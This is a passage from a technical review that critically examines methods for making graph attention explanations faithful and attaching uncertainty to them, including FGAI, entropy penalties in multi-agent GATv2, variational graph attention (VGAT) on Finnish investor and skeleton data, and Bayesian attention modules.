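This could be a real failure of attention if edges with small weights caused the damage. But such a large rise makes sense only if the share refers to predictions that were correct before the attack. In that case, the test no longer measures what drives the model's current predictions, which are mostly wrong. If attention had correctly identified the injected edges as the reason for the errors, removing the most attended edges would restore the correct predictions, and the measure would count this against attention.

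### Is stability part of faithfulness?

Hu and colleagues treat stability as an important factor in faithfulness because they think an explanation should change under large disturbances to the features that matter to the prediction, but stay the same under small disturbances.

One of the works they cite for this view, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), also contains the main objections to it. A constant explanation is the most stable of all, and a model may itself be sensitive to small changes, in which case making its explanation less sensitive can make the explanation less accurate. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) also warns against using sensitivity as the only measure. FGAI's first property rules out an arbitrary constant explanation by tying the new attention to the old, but this helps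 only to the extent that the old attention was faithful.

The objection about sensitive models applies to the examples that motivated FGAI. In *SEAT*, a classifier with ordinary attention labeled "This film is just plain horrible" negative with 99.9% confidence. When "film" was changed to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible", it labeled the review positive with 59.2% confidence, and its attention changed too. The two sentences mean the same to a person, but the model evidently processed them differently, so a faithful explanation should have changed. A faithful explanation should also change for a GAT whose F1 score falls from 0.82 to 0.24. In both cases the fault lies in the model rather than in its attention as an explanation.

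A model's reasoning can change even when its prediction does not. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* with a two-part text classifier. The first part selects about 20% of the words and the second predicts from those words alone, so the selection shows what information the prediction used. They replaced up to 10% of the words in film reviews with synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. For 31.8% of reviews, they found a version in which none of the selected words matched those selected originally, counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% of words replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

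A search found these worst cases, and ordinary noise would probably change the selection less. Still, they show that a small disturbance can change an explanation because the model has switched to other evidence. It is therefore better to expect a faithful explanation to stay the same only when the model's reasoning does. A stability test can expose an unfaithful explanation only if something else establishes that the reasoning did not change.

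Ju and colleagues suggest making the model more robust before testing its explanations, or leaving out predictions with low confidence. FGAI in effect does the first, and its most convincing results are about robustness. Attention weights are less likely to change in a model that resists attack. This helps anyone reading them, but it does not mean they explain a prediction on an undisturbed graph any better.

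Models trained with different random seeds are different models, so their explanations may legitimately differ. But *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues) traces such differences in self-explainable GNNs to redundancy, which arises when training does too little to keep explanations short. The paper also links redundancy to inaccurate explanations. Disagreement between seeds can therefore be a useful warning, though it does not prove that any one explanation is unfaithful.

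### Penalising spread-out attention

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, changed how the model uses each node's neighbours. They used reinforcement learning to train teams of three, four or five simulated robots, called agents. Each agent is a node that receives messages from all agents, including itself, through a single GATv2 layer and then chooses an action.

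The agents had three tasks. In blind navigation, each must reach its own goal without colliding with others it cannot sense. In the passage task, the team must pass through a narrow gap in a wall and regain its formation. In discovery, at least two agents must converge on a hidden landmark. Kailas and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ H(α), with H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

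H is the entropy of the attention weights α, which is highest when the weights are equal. With four agents, the entropy is 1.39 for equal weights and 0.17 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. λ is 10 for navigation and 50 for the other tasks.

They then explained each trained model in three ways: with its attention weights, with GNNExplainer, and with GraphMask, which keeps or drops each edge entirely. One score was Fid₊ − Fid₋, using absolute changes in the output, so it rewards explanations that are both necessary and sufficient. The other, unfaithfulness, measures only sufficiency:

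unfaithfulness = 1 − exp( −KL(output from the whole graph ‖ output from the explanation) )

It is 0 if the explanation alone gives the same output distribution as the whole graph and approaches 1 as the two diverge.

Without the penalty, GNNExplainer had the best combined score. Attention did slightly better on unfaithfulness in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and GNNExplainer in the other four. With the penalty, attention gave the most faithful explanations in the study on both measures, while GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask's explanations became more sufficient but less necessary, so its combined score hardly changed, and it remained the weakest method.

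This comparison is fairer than the 2019 tests of averaged attention because all three methods explained the same models. The setting also suits attention because, with a single layer, there are no weights to combine across layers.

Part of the improvement comes from how the test uses the weights. It treats each weight as the fraction of an edge to keep in the explanation and leaves the rest in the complement. Suppose four agents all send the message 1, and the test multiplies each message by its attention weight and by the relevant fraction. With equal weights, the whole graph gives 1, the explanation alone gives 0.25 and the complement gives 0.75. The combined score is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, although equal weights describe this model perfectly. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the explanation gives 0.94 and the complement 0.06, for a score of 0.88.

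The penalty thus produced models that this kind of explanation can describe well. This is useful because an agent that takes 97% of its input from one source is easier to explain than one that combines input from four. However, this does not show that ordinary, spread-out attention was misleading.

Kailas and colleagues support the penalty by arguing theoretically that lower entropy increases the distance between the explanation and its complement. For one agent, this distance is Σⱼ |2αⱼ − 1|. With four agents, it is 2 for equal weights and 4 when one weight is 1. But it is also 2 for weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which have half the entropy of equal weights. The distance grows only when a weight exceeds one half. They acknowledge that the distance is flat around equal weights, and give this as a reason to penalise entropy instead of training on the distance directly. The distance also compares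 edge masks, not outputs, so the evidence for a link to faithfulness comes from the experiments.

The penalty doesn't control where attention goes, and each agent also receives its own message, so an agent could satisfy the penalty by attending almost entirely to itself and ignoring the team. Its attention would then be a faithful explanation, but the agent would have stopped communicating. Reporting how much weight agents gave themselves would show whether this happened.

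Kailas and colleagues found little or no loss of task performance. In blind navigation with five agents, the success rate rose from 0.80 to 0.90. In the passage task with four agents, it rose from 0.69 to 1.00, but the share of runs without collisions between agents fell from 0.58 to 0.32 and the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1. In discovery with four agents, the success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.95 and the average time rose from 95 to 135 steps. Results varied widely between runs, so some of these differences may be noise, but the penalty may reduce performance in some tasks.

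The benefit also depends on the team size used in training. When Kailas and colleagues tested trained navigation policies on teams with up to three more agents, the penalty still improved attention's scores, but attention's lead over GNNExplainer shrank as the teams grew, until the two methods performed about equally well.

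## Variational graph networks: a variance for every attention weight

Stability training and entropy penalties change the attention weights but leave one number per edge in each head and layer. The variational graph attention network (VGAT) of Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis (2025) gives each weight a second number, a variance. They suggest that these uncertainties can be used to improve explainability and identify the statistically most important links. On this view, a weight of 0.4 that hardly varies is more informative than a weight of 0.4 that could easily have been 0.1. The argument works only if the second number measures how much the weight varies, which it does not do in the basic model, judging by the printed equations.

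### A layer with two branches

VGAT applies to graphs a design that Oleksiienko, Tran and Iosifidis (2022), in *Variational Neural Networks*, proposed for neural networks in general. Each layer has two copies with separate parameters. One copy computes a mean m and the other a number s, and the layer's output is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². A computer makes the draw as

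output = m + s × ε

where ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because all the randomness is in ε, gradient descent can adjust both copies in the usual way. With m = 2 and s = 0.5, for instance, three runs might give 2.3, 1.6 and 2.1. The next layer then receives a different input on each run, and the final output varies too. After many runs, the average output serves as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as its uncertainty.

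Bayesian and variational neural networks both give a different output on each run. A Bayesian network samples new parameters each time, while a variational network keeps its parameters fixed and samples the outputs of its layers. Oleksiienko and colleagues argue that each set of samples can count as a different network, so the spread of the outputs represents epistemic uncertainty. But if the second copy returns the same number for every input, they describe the noise it adds as aleatoric uncertainty for the layers that follow.

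They train these networks with ordinary loss functions, which do little to make the noise match the model's real uncertainty. Suppose the last layer outputs m + s × ε, the correct answer is y, and the loss is the squared error of a single run. The expected loss is

(m − y)² + s²

This is lowest when s is 0, so training drives the noise in the last layer towards zero, regardless of how uncertain the model should be. Averaging the outputs of several runs before computing the loss weakens this effect but does not reverse it. Bayesian methods often add a term to the loss that keeps the learned distribution close to a chosen starting distribution, which stops the noise from vanishing. In the hidden layers of a variational network, the effect is indirect, and noise can remain wherever the later layers are insensitive to it.

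The design still did reasonably well in tests of output uncertainty. Oleksiienko and colleagues generated artificial regression problems for which a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, gives the ideal distribution of predictions. They varied the amount of data, the noise and the number of inputs (from 10 to 1,000), and trained each model with ten random seeds. The variational networks came closer to the ideal distribution than two common methods, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons on each run, and Bayes by Backprop, which draws the parameters from normal distributions. Ensembles of separately trained networks came closer still, as did hypermodels, in which an additional model generates the network's parameters. The tests measured only the uncertainty of final outputs, so they do not show whether a variance inside the network, such as one attached to an attention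 weight, is accurate.

### How VGAT computes attention

A standard GAT adds a number for the receiving node to a number for the neighbour. VGAT uses a different formula. In each branch, it multiplies the node features by a learned matrix, applies the function tanh to every entry, and reduces the result to two numbers per node, r for its role as a receiver and q for its role as a sender. The score for the edge from j to i is

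Λᵢⱼ = f( rᵢ × qⱼ )

where f is an activation function. Another function, ρ, takes the place of the softmax and turns the scores into weights. The mean branch and the variance branch each have their own parameters, so every edge gets two scores, Λμ and Λσ.

Brody and colleagues proved that a GAT head, which adds a term for the receiver to a term for the neighbour, ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiving node. A head that multiplies the two terms can change the order. Suppose f is an increasing function and two neighbours have q = 2 and q = 1. A receiver with r = 1 gives them scores based on 2 and 1, so the neighbour with q = 2 comes first. A receiver with r = −1 gives them scores based on −2 and −1, so the order reverses. One head can therefore produce two rankings, but they are exact opposites. It still cannot solve a lookup task in which every node needs a different neighbour,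 and we can learn little about a particular pair of nodes from a thick line between them in a picture of its weights.

The printed formula also includes a mask that appears to be reversed. It multiplies the scores by 1 − A, where A would normally be the adjacency matrix, with 1 for each pair of connected nodes and 0 for every other pair. Read literally, this erases the scores of connected nodes and keeps those of unconnected ones. *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.dense.dense_gat_conv*, from the widely used GNN library PyTorch Geometric, does the opposite. It sets the score to minus infinity wherever A is 0, so the softmax gives those pairs no weight. Since 1 − A is 1 exactly where A is 0, it may have been meant to mark the scores to erase rather than the ones to keep.

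If ρ is a softmax, correcting the mask to A would not be enough, because the unconnected pair would get a score of 0 and still receive a share of the attention, as edges did in the GATT experiments.

The 2022 design squares the output of the second copy to obtain a variance, which cannot be negative. The VGAT equations use the second branch's output as the variance without squaring it, then take its square root, which fails for negative numbers unless an activation function removes them. In one passage, the 2022 paper mistakenly multiplies ε by s² instead of s, which would make the variance s⁴. None of this shows that the experiments were wrong, because the code may differ from the equations, but anyone rebuilding the model from the equations would have to settle these points.

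### A second set of weights

If we leave out the activation functions, a VGAT layer computes the new vector of node i as

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ mⱼ + √( Σⱼ bᵢⱼ vⱼ ) × ε

Here mⱼ and vⱼ are the messages that neighbour j sends in the mean branch and the variance branch. The weights a come from Λμ and the weights b from Λσ. The random number ε multiplies only the second part, and the layer does not sample the weights a. The weights b determine how much each neighbour's variance message adds to the noise in the output.

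For example, suppose node i has two neighbours with the following values:

| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight a in the mean branch | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weight b in the variance branch | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean message m | 1 | 2 |
| Variance message v | 4 | 0 |

The output has a mean of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 and a variance of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4. It changes from run to run, while the attention weights stay fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who took b as the variance of a would report the second weight as 0.3 with a variance of 0.9 (0.3 ± 0.95), even though that weight is constant and the second neighbour adds no noise. A variance of 0.9 is also impossible for a number between 0 and 1, whose variance cannot exceed 0.25.

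If ρ is a softmax, the weights b in each neighbourhood also add up to 1, so their average is 0.25 for a node with four neighbours and 0.02 for a node with fifty. If these weights were read as variances, attention would look more uncertain at nodes with few connections, whatever the data. The scores Λσ before normalisation have no fixed total, but they are not variances of the attention weights either, since the basic layer uses them only to compute b.

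The weights b indicate which neighbours the model uses to set the amount of noise in a node's output. This might help explain why a prediction is uncertain, but it does not show how uncertain the attention is. If the attention weights were fixed and the messages were independent, each with variance vⱼ, the variance of their weighted sum would be Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² vⱼ. VGAT does not impose this relation and learns b separately, so the link between a neighbour's attention weight and its share of the noise depends on training.

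To obtain the attention uncertainties, Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis run the network several times on the same input and combine the results into a mean and a variance for each connection, treating the second attention matrix as a variance.

Repeated runs are unnecessary when the attention is a learned matrix that stays the same for every input, because both the mean and the supposed variance can be read directly from the trained parameters. This saves computation but doesn't change how the values should be interpreted. ST-GCN, a network for recognising human actions, has such a matrix, with one learned importance value for each connection in the skeleton. AGCN, a related network, fits this case only partly because it adds a learned matrix to one computed from the input. A GAT computes all its attention from the node features, so its variational version has to process an input first.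 The variational GCN, VGCN, has uncertain outputs but no learned attention.

### Attention that does vary between runs

The second-layer attention weights in VGAT still differ from run to run, because the second layer computes them from the first layer's outputs, which are drawn at random. The first-layer weights stay the same because the node features do not change.

Suppose that an edge has second-layer attention weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 in four runs. Their mean is 0.6 and their variance is 0.005, so their standard deviation is 0.07. Now suppose that the second attention matrix contains 0.2 for the same edge in every run. If 0.2 were treated as a variance, the standard rule would add the average variance within runs (0.2) to the variance between runs (0.005), giving 0.205. The standard deviation would then appear to be 0.45 instead of 0.07, almost entirely because of a number that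 does not measure variation. A report of attention uncertainty should therefore give the variance between runs separately from the values in the second matrix.

The variation between runs measures how strongly attention reacts to the noise the network adds to itself. Training sets the amount of noise, but the loss has no term to calibrate it. A small variance could mean that the attention is robust, or simply that the noise is small. The variance also describes only one set of trained parameters. Two VGATs trained from different random seeds could each give steady attention but put the most weight on different neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter found similar differences between seeds in some of their text models.

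A small variance also does not mean that an edge is important. A neighbour whose message is zero may still receive a large attention weight on every run, and a ranking that favours large, steady weights would put that neighbour first. Variance cannot correct this because it only describes how much the weight varies, and the weight itself is misleading.

One could test whether the variance adds anything by removing edges with similar mean attention but different variances, one at a time, and comparing how much the prediction changes. If low variance marks the edges that matter, removing low-variance edges should change the prediction more. Matching the means would separate what the variance adds from what the ordinary attention weight already shows.

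### Removing uncertain weights

Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis also built two "uncertainty-aware" versions of VGAT, which use the variances to filter the attention before using it to combine messages.

The early-attention version (UA-EA-VGAT) joins the two branches sooner. It draws each node's features at random and then combines them using the filtered mean attention. Its equations are hard to reconcile because the definition of the layer contains no random draw of the attention, but in the written-out form of the same layer without the filter, the attention score is Λμ + √Λσ × ε. If the written-out form is correct, this is the only model in which the second matrix acts as a variance.

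Even then, it is the variance of a score before ρ normalises it, not of an attention weight. The same score variance can produce very different weight variances, depending on the average scores. Suppose a node has two neighbours, both scores have a variance of 1, and ρ is a softmax. If the average scores are equal, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.26. If one average is higher by 5, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03, because the softmax gives that neighbour nearly all the attention despite the noise.

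The other version, UA-FMCI-VGAT, keeps the structure of the basic VGAT. It combines the attention matrices from several runs, filters them, and replaces the original matrices in both branches with the results. FMCI stands for "fully Monte Carlo integrated", where Monte Carlo means estimating something from repeated random draws. This version needs no new training, which Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis justify by saying that its output distribution is identical to VGAT's. The distribution does keep the same form, a normal distribution with a computed mean and variance, but the values generally change if the filter removes anything. They can change even if it removes nothing, because each run now uses attention averaged over several runs instead of attention computed from its own draws.

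Filtering the variance branch can raise the model's reported confidence, because a neighbour whose doubtful entry is removed from the second matrix may stop adding noise to the output. Both versions apply ρ after the filter, so if ρ is a softmax, replacing an uncertain score with 0 does not remove the edge and could even strengthen it.

### The Finnish board membership study

The main test of VGAT uses data on investors in Finland from a 2023 study by Baltakys and colleagues, which Kanniainen led and Iosifidis co-wrote. *Predicting the trading behavior of socially connected investors* links investors who hold insider positions, such as directorships, in the same companies or belong to the same family, and combines this network with records of their trades.

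The data published under the same title, *Predicting the trading behavior of socially connected investors*, consist of eight sets of just under 2,400 to almost 22,000 observations each. The sets differ in whether the model predicts trading in the same period as the neighbours' trades or in the next one, whether a period is a day or a week, and whether the trades are purchases or sales. Each observation concerns one investor and one security, in a period when at least one neighbour was active. The label is positive if the investor traded the security in the same direction as at least one neighbour.

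According to a description of the project's code, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, a random walk through the network selects 49 others from each investor's neighbourhood. The model's input consists of the connections among these people, whether each neighbour traded in the relevant direction, and a vector that encodes each person's position in the whole network.

Tampere University's *New study indicates that some investors may take advantage* presents the 2023 method as a tool that could help regulators find people who may be trading on inside information from their contacts. *Topological Clustering of Agents in Hidden Information Contagions* (2024) explains that the 2023 study treated investors as suspicious if the model could predict their decisions very well from their contacts' trades. An investigator using the method could easily read a thick line between two investors as evidence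 of a tip.

Baltakys and colleagues tested whether the network matters by replacing each investor's neighbours with other investors at random. The real connections gave better predictions, which is good evidence that the connections as a whole contain useful information, but it doesn't show which connection drove any one prediction. Baltakys and colleagues also conclude that investors weigh their social connections differently. The GAT did better than the GCN on these data, which fits that conclusion but shows only that learned weights helped the model. A model can give two contacts different weights because one is a better statistical predictor, even if the investor has never exchanged information with either.

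For the variational models, Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis trained every model with ten random seeds and averaged the results. They also averaged the variational models over repeated runs. VGAT and VGCN did better than the ordinary GAT and GCN. Versions that started from a trained GAT or GCN, called IVGAT and IVGCN, did better still. The two filtered models had almost the same mean F1 score over the eight datasets as IVGAT:

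| Model | Uncertain attention | How the model is made | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVGAT | kept | starts from a trained GAT | 0.635 |
| UA-EA-VGAT | filtered | trained from scratch | 0.637 |
| UA-FMCI-VGAT | filtered | can reuse a trained VGAT | 0.632 |

Baltakys and colleagues resampled the data to a label ratio of 1 to 3. If one observation in four is positive, a model that labels everything positive has an F1 score of 0.4, so all three models learned something useful. Their scores differ very little. For example, one of the eight test sets might have 500 observations, 125 of them positive, and a model might find 80 of these with an F1 score of 0.635. Finding one more would raise the score on that set by about 0.005 and the mean over all eight by less than 0.001.

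Showing only the best models makes small differences harder to interpret. Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis tried many settings for the variational models, including where to place the activation functions and how many random draws to use in training, and showed the 20 best models of each type. Suppose 100 settings were equally good and their measured scores differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best 20 would then average about 0.014 above their true score, which is several times the differences in the table. This selection can favour the variational models over the ordinary ones, because they have more settings to try.

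The gain of 0.002 for UA-EA-VGAT cannot be credited to the filter, because this model has a different structure from IVGAT and needs training from scratch, while IVGAT starts from a trained GAT. UA-FMCI-VGAT is a cleaner comparison because it keeps the basic structure, and it scored 0.003 lower. At most, this suggests that the model can do without the filtered attention with little loss in score. That could be because the uncertain weights did not matter, because the filter removed few of them, or because the remaining neighbours held the same information. Removing the same number of weights at random would help to distinguish these explanations. If random removal also lowered the score by about 0.003, the variances would have contributed nothing to the choice of which weights to remove.

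VGAT's improvement over GAT is not evidence that the variances in its second attention matrix measure uncertainty either. Even if they don't measure it, noise during training can reduce overfitting, and averaging several runs can improve predictions much as an ensemble does.

### Skeletons, investor networks and line widths

Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis also made variational versions of ST-GCN and AGCN, two networks that classify human actions in video. The variational versions are called VST-GCN and VAGCN. Each video frame provides a graph whose nodes are the joints of the body and whose edges follow its anatomy, and the model combines information across joints and time. The researchers tested the models on three video datasets, NTU-60, NTU-120 and Kinetics. The NTU tests included people who did not appear in the training data, and new camera views or recording setups. Some models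 received only joint positions, while others also received the bones between them. The variational versions were slightly more accurate. Because these networks are much larger, the researchers tried only the placements of activation functions that had worked best on the investor data.

Pictures of investor networks and human skeletons show attention and its uncertainty. Each skeleton picture represents one NTU-60 video, with lines drawn over the first frame. Yellow lines mark the skeleton. The width of a blue line shows the mean attention between two joints, and the width of a red line shows the uncertainty of that attention. Each layer and each group into which the model divides the connections has a separate pair of drawings.

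The researchers rescaled the uncertainties (red lines) to the same range as the attention values (blue lines), so the thickest red line is as wide as the thickest blue line, however small the variance is. Within one drawing, a reader can see which connections have larger reported variances, but not whether a weight is 0.5 ± 0.01 or 0.5 ± 0.3. Drawing variances instead of standard deviations also exaggerates the contrast, because a tenfold difference in standard deviation is a hundredfold difference in variance. Error bars in the units of the attention weight would be easier to read, provided that the variance came from real variation in the weight.

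Oleksiienko, Kanniainen and Iosifidis report that attention is more uncertain in the skeleton models than in the investor models, and note that task difficulty may contribute to the difference. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two kinds of model compute attention differently and their learned variances have no common unit. A larger variance in one model therefore does not necessarily mean more uncertainty than a smaller variance in the other.

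None of their tests checks whether the pictures match what drives the predictions. The investor data would allow a simple test of necessity, because the input records whether each neighbour traded. A researcher could change that entry for one neighbour at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. If attention is informative, changing the entry for the neighbour with the thickest line should usually matter more than changing it for one with a thin line. For the skeletons, the equivalent would be to block the information passing between two joints in every layer where they interact. Until someone runs such tests, the pictures show what the layers computed, and a viewer who finds them convincing has judged only their plausibility. The model could be recognising a wave from something other than the arm, even if the picture plausibly has thick lines there.

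### Uncertainty across layers

The pictures show each layer separately, but a prediction depends on all of them. An explanation that combines weights from several layers also needs to combine their uncertainties. The following calculation illustrates this with invented uncertainties.

Shin and colleagues give the edge from node 40 to node 27 a path-based score of 0.475. It has the form

x + y × z

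where x = 0.25 is the edge's weight in the last layer, y = 0.25 is the weight that node 27 gives itself in the last layer, and z = 0.9 is the edge's weight in the first layer. Suppose that x and y each have a standard deviation of 0.05 and z has one of 0.1. If all three vary independently, the variance of the score is

0.05² + (0.25² × 0.1² + 0.9² × 0.05² + 0.05² × 0.1²) = 0.0052

The part in brackets is the variance of y × z. The standard deviation of the score is the square root of the total, so the score is 0.475 ± 0.07.

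Nearly 40% of this variance comes from the uncertainty in y, which is not a weight on the edge from 40 to 27, so a picture showing only the variances of x and z would omit it. The uncertainty in z contributes less than its size suggests, because the last layer passes on only a quarter of that path. Averaging an edge's variances over layers would miss both effects.

However, the three weights are not really independent. Both x and y are weights into node 27 in the last layer, so they share a softmax, and an increase in one requires a decrease elsewhere.

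Node 27 receives messages from four nodes, including itself. If their weights vary equally and every pair is equally correlated, that correlation must be −1/3 because the weights sum to 1. The standard deviation of the score then falls from 0.072 to 0.061. If x and y instead always move in exactly opposite directions, the standard deviation is 0.026. If they rise and fall together and the other two weights compensate, it is 0.098. The same three error bars are therefore compatible with uncertainties that differ almost fourfold, and plotting each weight's variance separately cannot show which is right.

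Some methods use a formula to carry variances from layer to layer instead of estimating them from repeated runs. *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (2021) reduces computation by ignoring the correlations between a layer's outputs, though it acknowledges that they are generally nonzero. Ignoring these correlations could be a serious error for attention weights that share a softmax.

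If a model already requires repeated runs, it is simpler to compute the whole score on each run and take the standard deviation of the scores. This automatically accounts for any correlations between the weights. In a two-layer VGAT, z would not vary, because first-layer attention depends only on the fixed input, so the spread would come entirely from x and y. The calculation would not directly use the entries of the second attention matrix, since they are not samples.

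## Other ways to attach uncertainty to attention and edge importance

VGAT adds noise to the node vectors, and its attention weights vary only because those vectors do. Other methods make the attention weights themselves random, vary the trained model, or put a probability distribution on the explanation. An error bar of ± 0.1 therefore measures a different kind of variation in each case.

### Attention scores with a learned variance

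Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, worked with medical records, where the same measurement can be clear for one patient and noisy for another. They started from RETAIN, a recurrent network that computes attention over time steps and over the features recorded at each step. Their version, UA, draws each attention score at random:

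z = μ(x) + σ(x) × ε

Here x is the patient's record and ε is the same kind of random noise as in VGAT. A softmax (for time steps) or tanh (for features) then turns z into the attention weight. The network computes both μ and σ from the record, so the spread can differ between patients. An earlier design drew each weight as either 0 or 1. If the probability of a 1 is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is always highest at p = 0.5. UA separates the size of a weight from its uncertainty. It also applies dropout to the parameters to capture epistemic uncertainty, while σ covers noise in the record.

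Unlike the entries of VGAT's second matrix, σ is the standard deviation of an attention score, but the training objective does little to calibrate it. Variational training normally includes a penalty for moving the learned distribution away from a prior chosen in advance. Heo and colleagues use the same distribution for both, so the penalty on the scores is zero. The objective then contains only the prediction loss and an ordinary penalty on large parameters, so, as in VGAT, noise can remain wherever it does little harm to predictions. A large σ may mean that the record is ambiguous, or just that the prediction hardly depends on that weight.

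On 4,000 intensive-care records, UA raised the AUROC for predicting death from 0.765 to 0.783. It also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 7.2% to 4.2%. A version with the same σ for every patient reached an AUROC of 0.776 and an ECE of 5.0%. This suggests that making the variance depend on the input improved the predictions, but none of these figures evaluate the attention.

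Clinicians also marked the variables they considered meaningful in the records of a small group of patients, on average 132 per record. UA attended to 87% of the marked variables and correctly excluded 82% of the others, compared with 75% and 68% for RETAIN. This is evidence that UA's selection of features is plausible, but it does not test the uncertainty of the attention. One could test the variance by checking whether the model's attention differs from the clinicians' marks more often for features with a large σ.

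The only evidence of that kind is one patient's case, which the researchers discussed with a physician. The patient had just gone onto a ventilator and had dropped from 15 to 10 on a scale of consciousness. UA gave both changes high attention with little spread. The spread was much larger for a slightly low heart rate and for a urine reading that had no earlier value for comparison. The example is sensible, but one chosen patient can't show that the variances are generally right. In another test, the researchers corrupted some features with noise, and UA identified 86% of them, against 59% for RETAIN. This did not test the variance either, because they used a cut-off on the attention weight.

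### Random weights with a fixed spread

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, applied random attention to GAT. Their method multiplies each exponential in the softmax by a random positive factor with mean 1, then divides by the new total. The weights stay positive and sum to 1, which adding noise to the weights themselves would not guarantee. The random factors follow either a Weibull or a lognormal distribution, both of which allow training by gradient descent.

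The training bound keeps the penalty that disappears in UA:

E[ log p(y | x, S) ] − KL( q(S | x) ‖ p(S) )

S stands for the random values before normalisation, q for their learned distribution and p for the prior. The "contextual" version of the prior depends only on the nodes sending messages. It represents how important each sender is in general, and q adjusts this for the particular receiver. The weight on the penalty rises gradually to 1 during training.

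However, the researchers choose the spread, and the model does not learn it for each edge. For the Weibull distribution, the spread depends on a number k, which the appendix to *Bayesian Attention Modules* gives as 1 for Cora, 10 for Pubmed and 100 for Citeseer. The standard deviation of the random factor is then 1, 0.12 and 0.013, respectively. A node in Cora with five equal scores would have attention weights of 0.20 ± 0.16, whatever the papers are about. With the Citeseer setting, the weights would be 0.20 ± 0.002. In the first layer, where the scores are fixed, the mean scores and k completely determine the variance, so an error bar adds no information about the edge. Second-layer scores also vary with the random output of the first layer.

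| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary GAT | 83.00% | 72.50% | 77.26% |
| Accuracy, lognormal attention | 83.34% | 73.04% | 78.76% |
| Accuracy, Weibull attention | 83.81% | 73.52% | 78.82% |
| Spread of the lognormal factor | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 |
| Spread of the Weibull factor | 1 | 0.013 | 0.12 |

Both random versions in the table use the contextual prior. The Weibull version was the most accurate on all three datasets, though on Cora its lead over ordinary GAT was about 8 of the 1,000 test papers. The lognormal version's settings make it doubtful that randomness caused the gain. Its spread of 10⁻¹⁵ is so small that the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks would round the random factor to exactly 1. Its prior was also so wide (a standard deviation of 10¹⁵) that the penalty could hardly influence training. If the printed settings are right,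 this version was practically an ordinary GAT, yet it achieved about 40% of the Weibull version's gain. Differences between runs or in tuning could explain a gain of that size.

Fan and colleagues also tested the uncertainty of predictions rather than explanations. In their model that answers questions about images, the share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 70.0% to 71.2%. Later work uses the design for similar reasons. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) links random attention across layers, and *Scalable Weibull Graph Attention Autoencoder for Modeling Document Networks* (2024) applies the design to linked documents and cites robustness as the benefit.

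### A steady weight with no effect

Even a perfectly measured variance can mislead. Suppose a node has three neighbours, A, B and C, whose messages are single numbers, and the model predicts the positive class if their weighted sum is above zero. The attention is random, and four runs give these weights:

| Neighbour | Message | Weights in four runs | Mean weight | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
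| A | 0 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.60 ± 0.007 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 ± 0.07 | 2.0 ± 0.7 |
| C | −1 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.20 ± 0.07 | −0.2 ± 0.07 |

The sum ranges from 0.7 to 2.9, so the model predicts the positive class every time. Silencing A's message changes nothing. Deleting A's edge and recomputing the weights makes the sum larger but never changes the class. Without B, the sum is negative in all four runs and the prediction flips. A reader who trusts large, steady weights would choose A as the explanation, although it has no effect on the class, and might dismiss B as too uncertain to matter.

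B and C also have the same mean weight and spread, although they move the prediction in opposite directions and B moves it ten times as far. The last column avoids these mistakes because it shows the spread of the weight multiplied by the message on each run. Heo and colleagues plot something similar for the intensive-care patient, showing the spread of how much each feature adds to the final score, which RETAIN's design lets them calculate. In a deeper GNN, the calculation would also have to include the later layers.

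### Dropout and ensembles

Researchers can get a spread of attention maps from an ordinary GAT by running it repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout, or by training an ensemble with different random seeds or samples of the data. Both methods estimate epistemic uncertainty.

With dropout, the error bar on an attention weight depends heavily on where the weight is recorded. The standard GAT recipe drops 60% of the attention weights after the softmax, and common software multiplies the rest by 2.5 to keep the average unchanged. A weight of 0.3 therefore becomes 0 in 60% of runs and 0.75 in the others, which gives 0.3 ± 0.37. For any weight, the standard deviation from this step is 1.22 times the weight, so an error bar recorded here mostly reflects the size of the weight and the dropout rate. Recording the weights just before this step leaves only the variation that comes from the rest of the network.

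If the maps agree, attention does not depend much on the seed or the dropped parameters, but the maps may still be unfaithful because all the models can share the same flaw. For instance, on BA-Shapes without added node features, every GAT has to split attention evenly, so the maps would agree perfectly whatever the models used to make their predictions.

Disagreement between the maps is just as hard to interpret, because each map can be faithful to its own model. The average map may then not describe any model in the ensemble.

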